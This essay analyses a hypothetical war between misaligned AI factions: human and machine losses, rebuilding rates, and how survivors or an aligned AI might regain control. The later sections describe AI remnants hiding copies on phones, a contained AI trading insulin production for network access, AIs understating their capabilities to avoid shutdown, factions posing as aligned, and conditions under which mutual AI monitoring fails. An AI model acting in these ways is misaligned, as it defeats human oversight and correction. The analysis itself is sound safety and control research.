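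But Ukraine had help. It joined its grid to the rest of Europe's within weeks of the invasion and has imported power ever since. Other countries sent transformers, generators and a lot of money, and about 6 million Ukrainians found refuge abroad. Russia has also mostly avoided hitting the reactors themselves, which supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity. In a worldwide war, no undamaged neighbour could send transformers, and every country would need new ones at once, when the wait in America is already over two years.

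Ukraine also kept its communications. Vermeer (2025) examines how losing them would harm people in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. The internet now links the control systems of power and water companies, banks, emergency services, traffic signals and armed forces. Vermeer expects a sudden worldwide shutdown to cause massive economic harm and serious harm to people's wellbeing, though the severity would depend on which functions failed and for how long.

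The same paper covers nuclear explosions in space, which produce a pulse that can damage electronics and long power lines over a huge area. Buildings block much of the pulse, and the walls of a large data centre may block more than most, but power lines are exposed. So people could lose their electricity while many of the chips survived, though the data centres would need power too. Vermeer warns that if the AI could restart from shielded robots or backups, people would have lost the power, computing and communications they needed to keep resisting it.

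### Famine after a nuclear war

AI factions that controlled nuclear weapons might also use them on cities and factories. Climate scientists have estimated how such strikes could affect food supplies far from the fighting.

*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models six nuclear wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The paper uses models of crops and wild fish to estimate how much food each country would have after its stores ran out. More than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the larger war, the weapons themselves kill about 360 million people, so most of the deaths are from hunger, many of them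 in countries that nobody attacked.

Other scientists think these figures are much too high. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of human extinction, cites modelling by Reisner and colleagues in which less soot forms and less of it spreads. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, finds that the most uncertain steps are the first, how much smoke burning cities would produce, and the last, how people would behave when food ran short. The uncertainty also builds up from one step to the next. The headline of Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), an article about that report, describes scientists as divided. Predictions range from a regional disaster to the worst famine in history.

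A war between AI factions wouldn't necessarily burn cities. The soot from a nuclear war comes mainly from cities, industrial sites and oilfields, and a warhead that hits an isolated data centre in a desert would burn very little. However, the world's largest cluster of data centres is in Northern Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington.

If Xia and colleagues are right about the largest war, about three eighths of humanity would be left. Even if each survivor could do as much as before, though starving people could not, the factions in the 20-to-1 case would have to lose over 98 percent of their capacity for humans to match them. The factions' machines don't need food, and cold weather would make their computers easier to cool. Darkness would hurt the factions mainly by reducing their solar power.

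### Disease, and food without farms

An engineered plague is the weapon whose effects on people and machines would differ most, because it would kill people and leave every chip and power station intact. It could still hurt a faction that needed human workers, though not a self-sufficient AI. Moersdorf and colleagues mention that in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, people might be too frightened to go to work, and the grid would fail because nobody was maintaining it.

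A biological attack might be aimed at crops. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines what would happen if all farming in the United States stopped suddenly, and concludes that the country could feasibly produce enough food without farms before its stores ran out. The report focuses on the United States because, if a country with some of the best factories and supply chains couldn't cope, probably no country could. One of the easiest methods to expand is to feed natural gas to bacteria that live on methane and then eat the bacteria. Companies already make protein this way, mostly for livestock.

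But this depends on gas pipelines, steel tanks and electricity. Industry can replace farms, at least in America, and without industry, farms can still produce a bit over half their normal yield. If a war destroyed both farms and industry, people would be left with a few months of stored food. This could happen if AI factions fought over power stations while one of them also attacked crops.

### How few people would be enough

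None of this makes a strong case that everyone would die. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction should be kept separate from even the worst disasters. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some could adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail everywhere. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a nuclear war would also be unlikely to wipe out humanity directly, even though roughly 12,500 warheads still exist.

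If 99.9 percent of people died, about 8 million would remain, which is within the usual range of estimates for the world's population before farming. Much smaller groups have grown, even after heavy losses. Fewer than 30 people settled Pitcairn Island in the Pacific in 1790, and within a few years most of the men had died, largely by killing each other, but by 1856 the island had almost 200 inhabitants. Other small groups have disappeared. The Norse settlements in Greenland had around 2,000 people at their height and were empty by about 1450. Bad luck can end a settlement of a few thousand people, but millions of survivors in hundreds of places would be very unlikely to all die out unless something was hunting them.

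People often name New Zealand as a likely refuge because it is an island nation that exports food and is far from most targets. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* tests this on the harsh assumption that all its trade stops. It finds that, among frost-resistant crops, a combination of wheat and carrots would feed the whole population from the least land. Current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 26 percent short of what people needed after a war with no effect on the climate, and 71 percent short in a severe nuclear winter. The study leaves out dairy products and meat waiting for export, which would help for a while. With some preparation, New Zealanders would probably survive.

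Human survivors would have very little with which to regain control. New Zealand produces about a quarter of one percent of the world's economic output. If it were the only country to come through untouched, the factions in the 20-to-1 case would have to lose 99.99 percent of their capacity before New Zealand matched them. The evidence on survival is some of the most reassuring on this subject, but it gives almost no reason to hope that humans would regain control.

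### When people have forgotten how to do the work

Humans may also lose essential skills before the war starts. Gruetzemacher describes a way of losing control without a hostile AI, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose survival skills and the ability to run their own infrastructure. Such a society would cope much worse with the first day of the war than Ukraine did, because Ukrainian engineers knew their own grid.

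Skills can fade quickly. Experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before they began using an AI tool that points growths out. A few months later, they found them in 22 percent when working without the tool. This is a single study of one task, and the patients in the two periods were different.

Suppose AI does 60 percent of the work of running a country's power, transport and food supply, and people could take over a third of that work if the AI vanished. People would then be doing 60 percent of the total, made up of the 40 percent they already did and another 20. If the war had also destroyed half the equipment, they could do only 30 percent. Humans would have lost 70 percent of their capacity, compared with 50 percent from the equipment damage alone. In the 20-to-1 case, the factions would then have to lose 98.5 percent of their capacity for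 humans to match them.

Institutions have the same problem as skills. A government needs records of who its citizens are, who owns what and where the medicine is. Ukraine protected such records at the start of Russia's invasion by copying them to data centres abroad, many of them Amazon's. That was a good decision in that war, but in a war between AI factions such data centres would be among the first things destroyed.

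The timing of the war therefore matters. The longer companies and governments keep handing work to AI, the less people can do without it, and meanwhile AI systems come closer to not needing people. If the war came soon, both sides would still depend on each other, but if it came later, probably only the humans would be dependent. The exceptions are people who never handed the work over. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that some small farms still use traditional methods and could teach others, and the same may be true of old engineers and radio hobbyists.

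### Four kinds of war compared

A real war would probably mix the four kinds below. The entries are judgements based on evidence about both sides' losses. The cyberattack entry is the least certain because no known cyberattack has stopped a whole country's infrastructure for months.

| Kind of war | Likely human losses | Likely AI losses | Effect on humans' relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Power, water and payments for days or months, with deaths rising steeply the longer it lasts | Control of machines and some running copies, while most chips and stored copies survive | Little change, or worse where people can no longer run things by hand |
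| Strikes on compute and power | Moderate where repairs and outside help continue, as in Ukraine; harvests down 35 to 48 percent if industry fails worldwide | Data centres and power supply, with slow recovery if chip factories go too | Best chance of improvement |
| Nuclear | Hundreds of millions directly in a large war, and possibly billions more from famine | Many data centres, factories and grids, but hidden or buried machines survive and need no harvest | Probably worse, unless soot is limited and the factions lose almost everything |
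| Biological | Anything up to most of the population, with buildings and machines intact | Only the workers a faction still needs | Much worse, and worst of all against self-sufficient AI |

While both factions still depended on people, each would have some reason to avoid using plague as a weapon, because a disease that spread would kill its own workers along with its rival's. The first faction to become self-sufficient would no longer have that reason. It could then cripple its rival by killing the people who kept the rival's power stations running, without losing anyone it needed itself.

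## Which side rebuilds first

If humans came out of the war with more capacity than the AI factions had left, they would have to act before the factions caught up. How long they had would depend on the size of their initial lead and how quickly each side rebuilt.

### How long a human lead would last

A simple model gives a feel for the times involved. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. Let each side's capacity grow steadily from its post-war level, doubling every *T*<sub>a</sub> years for the AI factions and every *T*<sub>h</sub> years for humans. If humans start with *r* times the factions' combined capacity, their lead ends after

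log<sub>2</sub>(*r*) / (1/*T*<sub>a</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>h</sub>)

years. The top line is the number of doublings by which the factions are behind, and the bottom line is the number they gain on humans each year.

If the factions began the war with 20 times the human capacity, humans might have no lead afterward. A war that destroyed 98 percent of the factions' capacity and 60 percent of humans' would leave the two sides level. If the factions instead began with four times the human capacity, the same losses would leave them with 8 percent of prewar human capacity and humans with 40 percent, a fivefold human lead. If the factions then doubled their capacity every year and humans doubled theirs every ten years, the lead would last about 2.6 years.

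| AI losses | Human losses | AI doubling time | Human lead at the start | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 1 year | 5 times | 2.6 years |
| 98% | 60% | 3 months | 5 times | 7 months |
| 98% | 90% | 1 year | 1.25 times | 4 months |
| 98% | 90% | 3 months | 1.25 times | 1 month |
| 99.9% | 60% | 1 year | 100 times | 7.4 years |
| 99.9% | 60% | 3 months | 100 times | 20 months |
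| 90% | 60% | Any under 10 years | None | Humans never lead |

How fast the AI factions rebuild matters most. If they rebuild four times as fast, the human lead falls to about a quarter. Destroying more of the factions' capacity helps surprisingly little, because they need only one more doubling to recover from each further halving. With a one-year doubling time, a war that left them with a twentieth as much capacity would add less than five years to the lead. The speed of human recovery matters even less, since the 2.6-year lead would shrink only to 2.3 years if humans didn't rebuild at all.

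### When machines still need people

Only self-sufficient AI could double its capacity in a year. If the factions can't maintain themselves without people, humans could keep their lead. If a tenth of a faction's chips failed each year, its capacity would halve every six and a half years. If human capacity doubled every ten years, a fivefold human lead would then become tenfold in about four years.

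Humans might overtake the factions even if they were weaker when the war ended. In the 20-to-1 case, factions that lost 95 percent of their capacity would still be two and a half times as strong as humans who had lost 60 percent. If the factions' chips kept failing and people kept rebuilding, humans would match the factions after about five years. Humans would have to survive until then and keep the factions from hiring or coercing people to make up for their lack of workers.

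If a faction's machines could expand by themselves but doubled only every five years, a fivefold human lead would last 23 years. If they doubled every eight years, it would last more than 90. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes two stages beyond bare adequacy. At "parity", removing the machines would slow an industry more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the industry would speed up if the people left. Cotra expects the industries that make and run AI to move through these stages mainly by deploying AI more widely and building enough robots for it to control, so a faction that lost its robots could fall back a stage.

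Even a faction without factories could grow somewhat by improving its software. In an earlier issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AIs could train smaller versions of themselves or write more efficient code to fit more copies on the same chips. A faction that doubled its copies would get more thinking done, but it would still have no one to repair power lines. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually.

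### How quickly societies recover from war

In 1977, the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared countries' output after the two world wars with the path predicted from their earlier growth. The losers fell far below that path but returned to it within about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this the "phoenix factor", and it is the best-known optimistic finding on human recovery.

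A ten-year doubling time fits Organski and Kugler's result quite well. A society whose output fell by 60 percent and then doubled every ten years would catch up with a trend of 2 percent annual growth after about 18 years. But they studied mostly industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan recovered with help from the richest country in the world.

In *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues (2013) later tested the phoenix factor on the most severe wars after 1920 and found that it depends on how developed a country was to begin with. Populations made up their losses everywhere. The most developed economies recovered within a generation, less developed ones recovered only partly, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty. This is bad news for humans after a war between AI factions, since the people most likely to have food would be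 those in the least industrial places. The same study found that foreign aid made little difference to the richest countries' recovery, while the poorest needed huge amounts of it for a long time.

Recovery looks worse in broader samples of wars than after the world wars. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 countries since 1870. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where it is fought falls nearly 10 percent below its earlier trend after about four years. Output is still 5 percent below trend after eight years, and a full recovery takes about twelve. *The Economic Consequences of War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 135 conflicts over the past 75 years, excluding the world wars. Output fell by an average of 12 percent, with no recovery even after a decade, and the falls were larger in civil wars than in wars between states.

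All these losses are much smaller than the 60 percent in the worked case, so the studies don't show how fast a society would grow after losing that much. But they suggest that people often fail to repair even moderate damage within ten years. One reason is that the fighting starts again. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in a chapter for the International Monetary Fund, find that about 40 percent of countries relapse into conflict within five years. Where peace lasts, the average country has recovered only about half of its lost output after five years.

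Some countries do much better. Bosnia's economy grew by an average of 24.5 percent a year in the five years after its war ended in 1995, a rate that doubles output in just over three years. But Bosnia received aid worth about 20 percent of its output each year, and a worldwide war would leave no outside donors. Nepal, another of the chapter's successful cases, grew by 4.5 percent a year, which doubles output in about 16 years. In the worked case, growth at Bosnia's pace would lengthen the human lead from 2.6 years to 3.4, and Nepal's pace would shorten it to 2.5.

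Studies of bombed cities are more encouraging. American bombing destroyed nearly half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most of these cities had regained their former share of the country's population within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima had returned to its earlier population growth trend by about 1975. West German cities also recovered, but East German ones did not. These studies measure where people live, though, and a city can refill from the surrounding countryside only if people there have survived.

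Economists usually explain fast recoveries after war by the knowledge that survives, such as engineers' knowledge of how to rebuild ruined factories. Balima and colleagues find that labour recovers first after a modern war, as soldiers and refugees come home. Machinery and buildings recover more slowly, partly because investors fear more fighting and firms can't borrow. An AI faction would keep its knowledge in stored copies and would not need a bank loan. If surviving knowledge is what drives fast recovery, AI factions would be better placed than people to rebuild. They would still face the risk of another war, however, and a faction with a surviving rival would have to put some of its scarce capacity into defence.

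### How fast automated industry could grow

Nobody has seen a fully automated economy, so estimates of its growth have to be calculated. The most detailed recent attempt is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry uses. From these, Binder estimates how quickly all the industries together could build a second copy of themselves if robots did all the work.

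The answer is about a year using American production methods from 2017. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories would have no workers. An economy that builds its own workers could staff those factories. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would also pay for itself in six weeks.

Worse assumptions change the result less than one might expect. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a longer account of the calculation, assumes robots and computing are ten times as expensive and still finds a doubling time of just over two years at today's working hours. If the economy reinvests only half its output, Binder gets 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the figure is closer to two years than one.

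Better methods could make growth faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months once factories no longer have to suit human workers. Such factories wouldn't need offices, and they could use cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Some factory designs from 1947 would be better than modern ones, since they used more workers and less machinery. A faction might build crude, quick factories like these after a war. The three-month doubling time in the worked cases is a little shorter than this range.

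One reader of Part 3 estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a machine shop a fifth of normal size, because many industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller. No such shop exists, but at that rate humans would lose a fivefold lead in less than three months.

Construction delays work in the other direction. In a one-sector version of the model, where the growth rate would be *v* without delays and new plants take *τ* years to start working, the actual rate *g* satisfies

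*g* = *v*e<sup>−*gτ*</sup>.

If every new plant takes two years to start working, an economy that would otherwise double in ten and a half months takes about 22 months to double. Delays slow growth more in a faster-growing economy, because the money, steel and labour tied up in an unfinished plant could have produced more elsewhere. Binder's estimates assume that robots working day and night would build as fast as today's best projects. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

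### Why growth might start slowly

Assuming a constant doubling time makes the factions' rebuilding look too fast, because an economy reaches its top growth rate only when it has the right mix of industries, with a great deal of machinery, metal and construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* calculates how long the American economy would take to reach that rate after full automation. Machinery output could double within months, but electricity would take between 2.4 and 4.3 years to double for the first time, depending mainly on whether factories ran around the clock. Its second doubling would take another 1.4 to 1.9 years.

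If AI capacity followed that schedule for electricity, the fivefold human lead would last about 4.5 to 8 years instead of 2.6. This estimate applies best if the war destroyed power stations, because electricity is already the slowest of the important industries to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* shows that a single slow industry can limit how fast the whole economy grows, because the limit depends on how long that industry takes to make up for the materials and equipment used to build it.

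Binder's schedule also keeps human living standards at today's level, which a faction would have no reason to do. The gain from neglecting people might be limited, though, because reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output barely speeds up growth, as the machinery industries can't expand any faster. A better reason to expect a faction to start faster is that it would already have turned much of its industry over to making machines during the war.

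Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts wouldn't help much either. Even when Part 2 assumes that capital is unrealistically easy to recycle, recycling saves at most a few months. Much of the capital that could be spared is housing, which is of little use for making turbines.

### Objections to rapid growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine reasons why growth might not become explosive. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is not justified. Regulation, one of the biggest uncertainties it identifies, could slow growth a lot in peacetime, but probably not after a war between AI factions. Physical bottlenecks, another uncertainty it identifies, could be worse after a war than before.

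The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts for using models without diminishing returns to capital. Binder's calculation similarly assumes that doubling the number of every type of machine doubles output. The criticism is a serious objection to the claim that an economy could keep doubling far beyond its present size, but a weaker one to the claim that a faction could recover. In the main worked case, the factions overtake humans once they regain about 12 percent of their pre-war capacity. They could do that with mines and building sites they already know, long before oil or copper ran short.

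A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objects that the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair because the input-output tables can't show whether robots will be good enough to replace every worker.

The most relevant objection, from a commenter on Part 1, is that production of advanced chips could hold back the whole expansion, perhaps only after several doublings, because the industry is so complicated and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build chip factories early and in large numbers. But Binder is describing an economy already arranged for growth, and after a war a faction would have to start with whatever was left.

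A shortage of new chips might not matter at first, though. Part 1's central estimate is that one server with eight chips could do the thinking of more than a hundred human workers. At that rate, a remnant with 10,000 chips could direct about 160,000 robots working human hours, with each copy of its AI handling many jobs at once. If the work took a hundred times as much computing, the remnant could still direct about 1,600. A badly damaged faction would probably run out of robots or electricity before chips.

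The bigger problem for such a faction is that it can't shrink every industry evenly. Binder's calculation would give the same growth rate for an economy 2 percent of the size if every industry shrank in proportion. But some equipment can't be scaled down, and half a lithography machine can't print chips. A faction left with 2 percent of its capacity might have plenty of steel but no way to make transformers, and it would have to fill that gap before its economy could keep doubling. The time this took could matter more than the growth rate afterwards.

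### Repairs, hidden reserves and rivals

The rebuilding model treats everything a side has lost as beyond repair, but a lot of wartime damage is repairable, and repairs could end a human lead much sooner. Suppose that when the fighting stops, both sides can repair 5 percent of their broken capacity each month. In the worked case, the factions have 98 percent of their original 4 units to repair, while humans have 60 percent of 1 unit. The factions would gain about 0.2 units in the first month, compared with 0.03 for humans, and would draw level after two months. If the loss of workers limited both sides to repairing 1 percent a month, the factions would take ten months to draw level.

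The repair rate behind these figures is pessimistic for humans, because a faction with 2 percent of its machines working could hardly repair 5 percent of everything else in a month unless it found workers elsewhere. But the figures show that humans would gain much more time from a war that destroyed equipment than from one that only disabled it.

Hidden reserves would also shorten the lead. If the factions had secretly kept another 2 percent of their pre-war capacity, humans would have two and a half times the factions' capacity instead of five times, and their lead would last about a year and a half. A hidden 8 percent would eliminate the lead. People might not discover the reserves until they had already acted as if they were ahead.

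Humans would have more time if the factions stayed enemies. Against two equal factions, humans would begin ten times as strong as each and stay ahead for about 3.7 years. But the two factions probably wouldn't recover at the same pace. Binder points out that with a one-year doubling time, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even with a six-month head start, a faction would have about 40 percent more capacity than its rival. Under Lanchester's square law, it could then destroy the rival and keep about 70 percent of its own forces.

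Humans would then face a single faction, which might have captured whatever its rival had rebuilt. A more evenly matched second war could set both factions back again and give people more time, but it could also destroy much of what people had repaired since the first.

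## What humans or an aligned AI would have to do with the opening

A lead over the AI factions would give people a chance to take back control. To use it, they would need to find out that the factions were weak, agree on who was in charge, secure electricity and computing power, and remove the factions' remnants. They could safely reconnect their networks only after all this, because any surviving remnant could use the networks to spread.

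### Finding out that the factions are weak

Survivors with few working communications would struggle to tell a beaten faction from one in hiding, because both go quiet. Suppose they think a silent faction is equally likely to be finished or hiding, and that a hidden faction has a 10 percent chance of giving itself away each month. The chance that the faction is finished would then be only 68 percent after seven months of silence, and 93 percent after two years. But if the factions double their capacity every three months, even a fivefold human lead would last only about seven months. Survivors could miss the opening if they waited to be sure, but by acting early they could lose everything they had left to a faction with hidden reserves.

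Gruetzemacher's framework for regaining control of an AI is the closest thing to a manual for this situation, but it omits detection and verification, which Gruetzemacher calls crucial. The best evidence on how officials might cope comes from role-play. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which 50 people, about a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, advised an imaginary president. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were taking over factories around the world.

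In every exercise, the participants' response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they wanted to mobilise against it. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks, and they didn't think they could do both. Survivors of a war between several AI factions would face the same problem with less information. If they mistook a faction's last attack for another country's, they might spend the opening fighting each other.

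### Who would be in charge

Somebody would have to decide which power stations to restart and which data centres to keep switched off, and other people would have to obey. The RAND participants thought the US government was poor at shutting down networked machines, most of which belong to companies. They also had no detailed list of which infrastructure to unplug first. In one exercise, participants said a rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet systems needed to give orders. If a remnant of an AI could imitate a general's voice, people could doubt every real order they received.

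Ordinary people would also act without waiting for instructions. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

Governments could settle some of this beforehand. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for laws, passed before a crisis, that establish the authority to restrict dangerous AI, with stronger powers for greater threats. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, California and the US Congress were both considering emergency shutdown proposals in November 2026, but none was law or defined what would trigger a shutdown. After a war, the officials with the legal power to act might also be dead or out of reach. Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who run infrastructure may need standing instructions for that case.

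One working government would not be enough, since an AI remnant could survive in any country. Gruetzemacher notes that a country dealing with an AI spread across borders would need other countries' cooperation or a willingness to violate their sovereignty. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, which would make cooperation harder.

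### Restoring power without waking the remnants

Any authority would want to restore electricity quickly, because waterworks and hospitals need it. But the same electricity could run a remnant's chips. People would have to occupy an area's data centres, or disconnect them from the grid, before restoring power there.

They could then leave the networks off for longer. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI might stay contained if people restored power but kept networks and consumer devices disconnected. A remnant that restarted in one data centre could still do harm there, but could not easily copy itself elsewhere or coordinate with other remnants.

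But almost everything else people need also runs on networks. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause enormous supply shocks or a complete breakdown of supply chains. A hospital with electricity but no way to order medicine would want its connection back within a week, and so would every warehouse and bank. An authority that refused to reconnect them would have to explain why people should go without medicine because of an AI that nobody had detected for months.

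### Containing an AI and neutralising it

Gruetzemacher separates two stages of dealing with an AI that has escaped human control. Containment stops it from acting freely by taking away what it runs on, such as data centres and power, but the AI may still exist. Neutralisation removes the threat itself. Gruetzemacher warns that if people lift containment without neutralising the AI, they would face the same threat again.

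A war between AI factions would do much of the containment for people. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures would shut down power and production across whole countries, and would probably harm billions of people through lost food, water and medical care. After a war, much of this would already have happened, so survivors would not have to make the decision that Gruetzemacher considers hardest. This supports the hope that humans could regain control, but the containment would weaken as people repaired power lines and networks.

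Humans or an aligned AI would still have to neutralise the rival AIs, and a faction might have prepared for this by hiding copies of itself on people's phones to restart later. Even without such a plan, copies left on machines would probably start running again when the machines did. A restarted copy would also have information about how its previous attempt had failed.

Finding every copy would be nearly impossible. If a faction had hidden 1,000 copies and searchers had a 99 percent chance of finding each one, they would have about 1 chance in 23,000 of finding them all. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.99 percent chance of finding each one. But a stored copy can't do anything without chips, so people would do better to control the large collections of chips, which are much harder to hide. This wouldn't stop a copy from running slowly across thousands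 of phones, but it would limit how much the copy could do.

Gruetzemacher thinks the surest method is to replace all network and computing equipment, but doubts that a society would do this unless the harm had come close to threatening humanity's existence. A war between AI factions might well cause that much harm, and it would also have destroyed much of the old equipment. But without chip factories, survivors couldn't replace it. They might go years without daring to connect the working chips left in data centres.

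A contained AI that was still running could also try to persuade the people guarding it to let it out. If it offered to run a region's insulin production in exchange for a network connection, they would find it hard to refuse.

### When one group restarts an AI

The survivors would probably be split into many groups, each with its own reasons to use AI. Suppose there are 20 groups. Restarting an AI is worth 10 points to the group that does it, but has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every group loses 100 points. The group's own expected loss is 2 points, so it gains by going ahead. The expected loss across all 20 groups is 40 points, four times the benefit. A group that expected its neighbours to restart an AI would have even more reason to do so first.

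The RAND exercises suggest that this temptation is realistic. In all four, at least some participants wanted to develop and deploy AI quickly to defend against AI-enabled attacks. Christiano similarly worries that people in peacetime may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. People who were hungry or losing a war with their neighbours would be much more tempted to do so.

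Good behavior from a restarted AI would not prove that humans had regained control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "suspended" loss of control for a situation in which an AI will eventually escape control but hasn't yet. Safeguards may be holding it back, or it may be gathering resources, and people may not know which. Stix and colleagues compare every deployment to a roll of the dice. If each restart had a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, 100 restarts would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

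### What an aligned AI could do

An aligned AI would be much better than people at most of these tasks. It could search machines for remnants and coordinate repairs on several continents at once. It would also rebuild faster. Suppose a remnant that reinvests everything doubles its capacity every year, while an aligned AI uses a fifth of its output to keep people alive and grows a fifth more slowly. If the aligned AI started with five times the remnant's capacity, it would stay ahead for about 11.6 years. If it used half its output for people and grew half as fast as the remnant, it would stay ahead for about 4.6 years. Humans with the same starting lead who doubled their capacity every ten years would stay ahead for about 2.6 years.

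To get that lead, an aligned AI would have to survive a war in which its data centres were targets and it had fragile humans to protect. If only a stored copy survived, people would have to find chips to run it on before it could help.

Speed could also conflict with obedience. In the comments on Christiano's essay about strategy-stealing, Wei Dai argues that an AI which respects people's short-term wishes will respect their mistakes too, and that unaligned AIs can take advantage of those mistakes. A common one is rejecting a good plan because it is too complicated to understand. Christiano replies that the wishes could be broad, such as gaining influence that people could later use however they wanted. Survivors might ask an AI to remove the remnants and then hand over the power stations. That would let it act quickly, but it would have to interpret the request correctly when nobody had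 time to check its work.

The problem is most acute in destroying remnants. Gruetzemacher considers Vermeer's idea of a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down rogue AI on the systems where it had spread. To work, the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, so people would have to trust it completely.

The aligned AI would also have to use its lead to stop the remnants of the rival AIs from growing. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni shows that one well-aligned AI may not protect people for long if others keep growing. AIs that give resources to humans have less left for growth, so those that give nothing gradually overtake them. An 11-year lead would be plenty of time to prevent this.

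### How survivors would know that it was aligned

Every faction would gain from posing as the aligned AI. If one aligned AI and the remnants of three factions all claimed to be on the human side, and people could not tell them apart, they would have a one in four chance of choosing the aligned one. They could watch how each behaved, but a damaged faction that needed human workers would have good reason to treat them well until it had working robots again.

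Catching an AI in a lie about its strength would be weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. Mohseni models humans who would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. In this model, all such AIs hide their abilities, aligned or not, if they are not too common and hiding is easy enough. An aligned AI might understate its strength because it expected frightened survivors to switch it off before it could help them.

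Survivors might ask several AIs to monitor one another. Mohseni's model shows when this fails. Let *x* be the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to humans, *q* the chance that monitors catch a misaligned AI when all the monitors are honest, and *σ* the share of its resources that it loses when they do. Misaligned AIs die out only if their share of the AI population starts below

1 − *x* / (*σq*).

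If aligned AIs leave people a fifth of the resources, monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, and the penalty is 80 percent, monitoring works only while less than half of the AI population is misaligned. If the chaos after a war cut detection to 30 percent, that limit would fall to one sixth. Most of the AIs left after a war between misaligned factions would probably be misaligned, so monitoring would fail from the start. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the AI population. These would have to be people, and they would need expertise, equipment and reliable records from before the war.

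Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove beforehand that an advanced AI is safe, even under good conditions, because an AI with the right goals can still malfunction. Survivors would have to act on an estimate of how likely an AI is to be safe. They would be in the best position if people had studied a particular AI for years before the war and stored a copy where no faction could alter it.

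A well-meaning AI could also win without giving people control. In another of Mohseni's results, the more reliably people can correct an AI, the more it has to care about them before it will accept correction. An AI that cared a lot about human welfare but less about human choices might feed everyone but keep control of the power stations.

### Bargaining with what is left

People who couldn't regain full control might still be able to bargain with the surviving factions. Mohseni's model gives conditions for this. Let *x* now be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce without people, and *γ* the fraction that people could destroy if talks failed. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them that share only if

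*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

The right-hand side measures people's leverage, and a war could increase both parts of it. Suppose AI had made resources five times as productive in human hands before the war, so that people needed only a fifth of them. If the AI could produce 95 percent of its output without people, and people could destroy 2 percent, their leverage would be 0.07, short of the 0.2 they needed. Now suppose the war destroyed most of the AI's robots, so that it could produce only 60 percent of its output without people. Its total output would also be much smaller, so the same sabotage might destroy 20 percent of it. People's leverage would then rise to 0.6.

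But people would also need a larger share, because the war would have wrecked their tools too. If resources were only twice as productive as before AI, people would need half of them, and a share of 0.6 would still be enough. If resources were only one and a half times as productive, people would need two thirds, and 0.6 would be too little.

The terms could also be much worse than this suggests, because the condition only shows what the AI would be willing to accept. Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people that minimum or just enough to keep them working, whichever was more. After a war, the minimum could be very low for, say, a town whose water pumps run on a faction's electricity.

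If two factions competed for the same workers, they could bid the human share up to as much as 1 − *θ*, or 40 percent in the example. To keep those gains, the workers would have to agree not to undercut each other. Otherwise only a few groups would gain, such as the only crew that could run a dam, and everyone else could still end up worse off than before AI existed.

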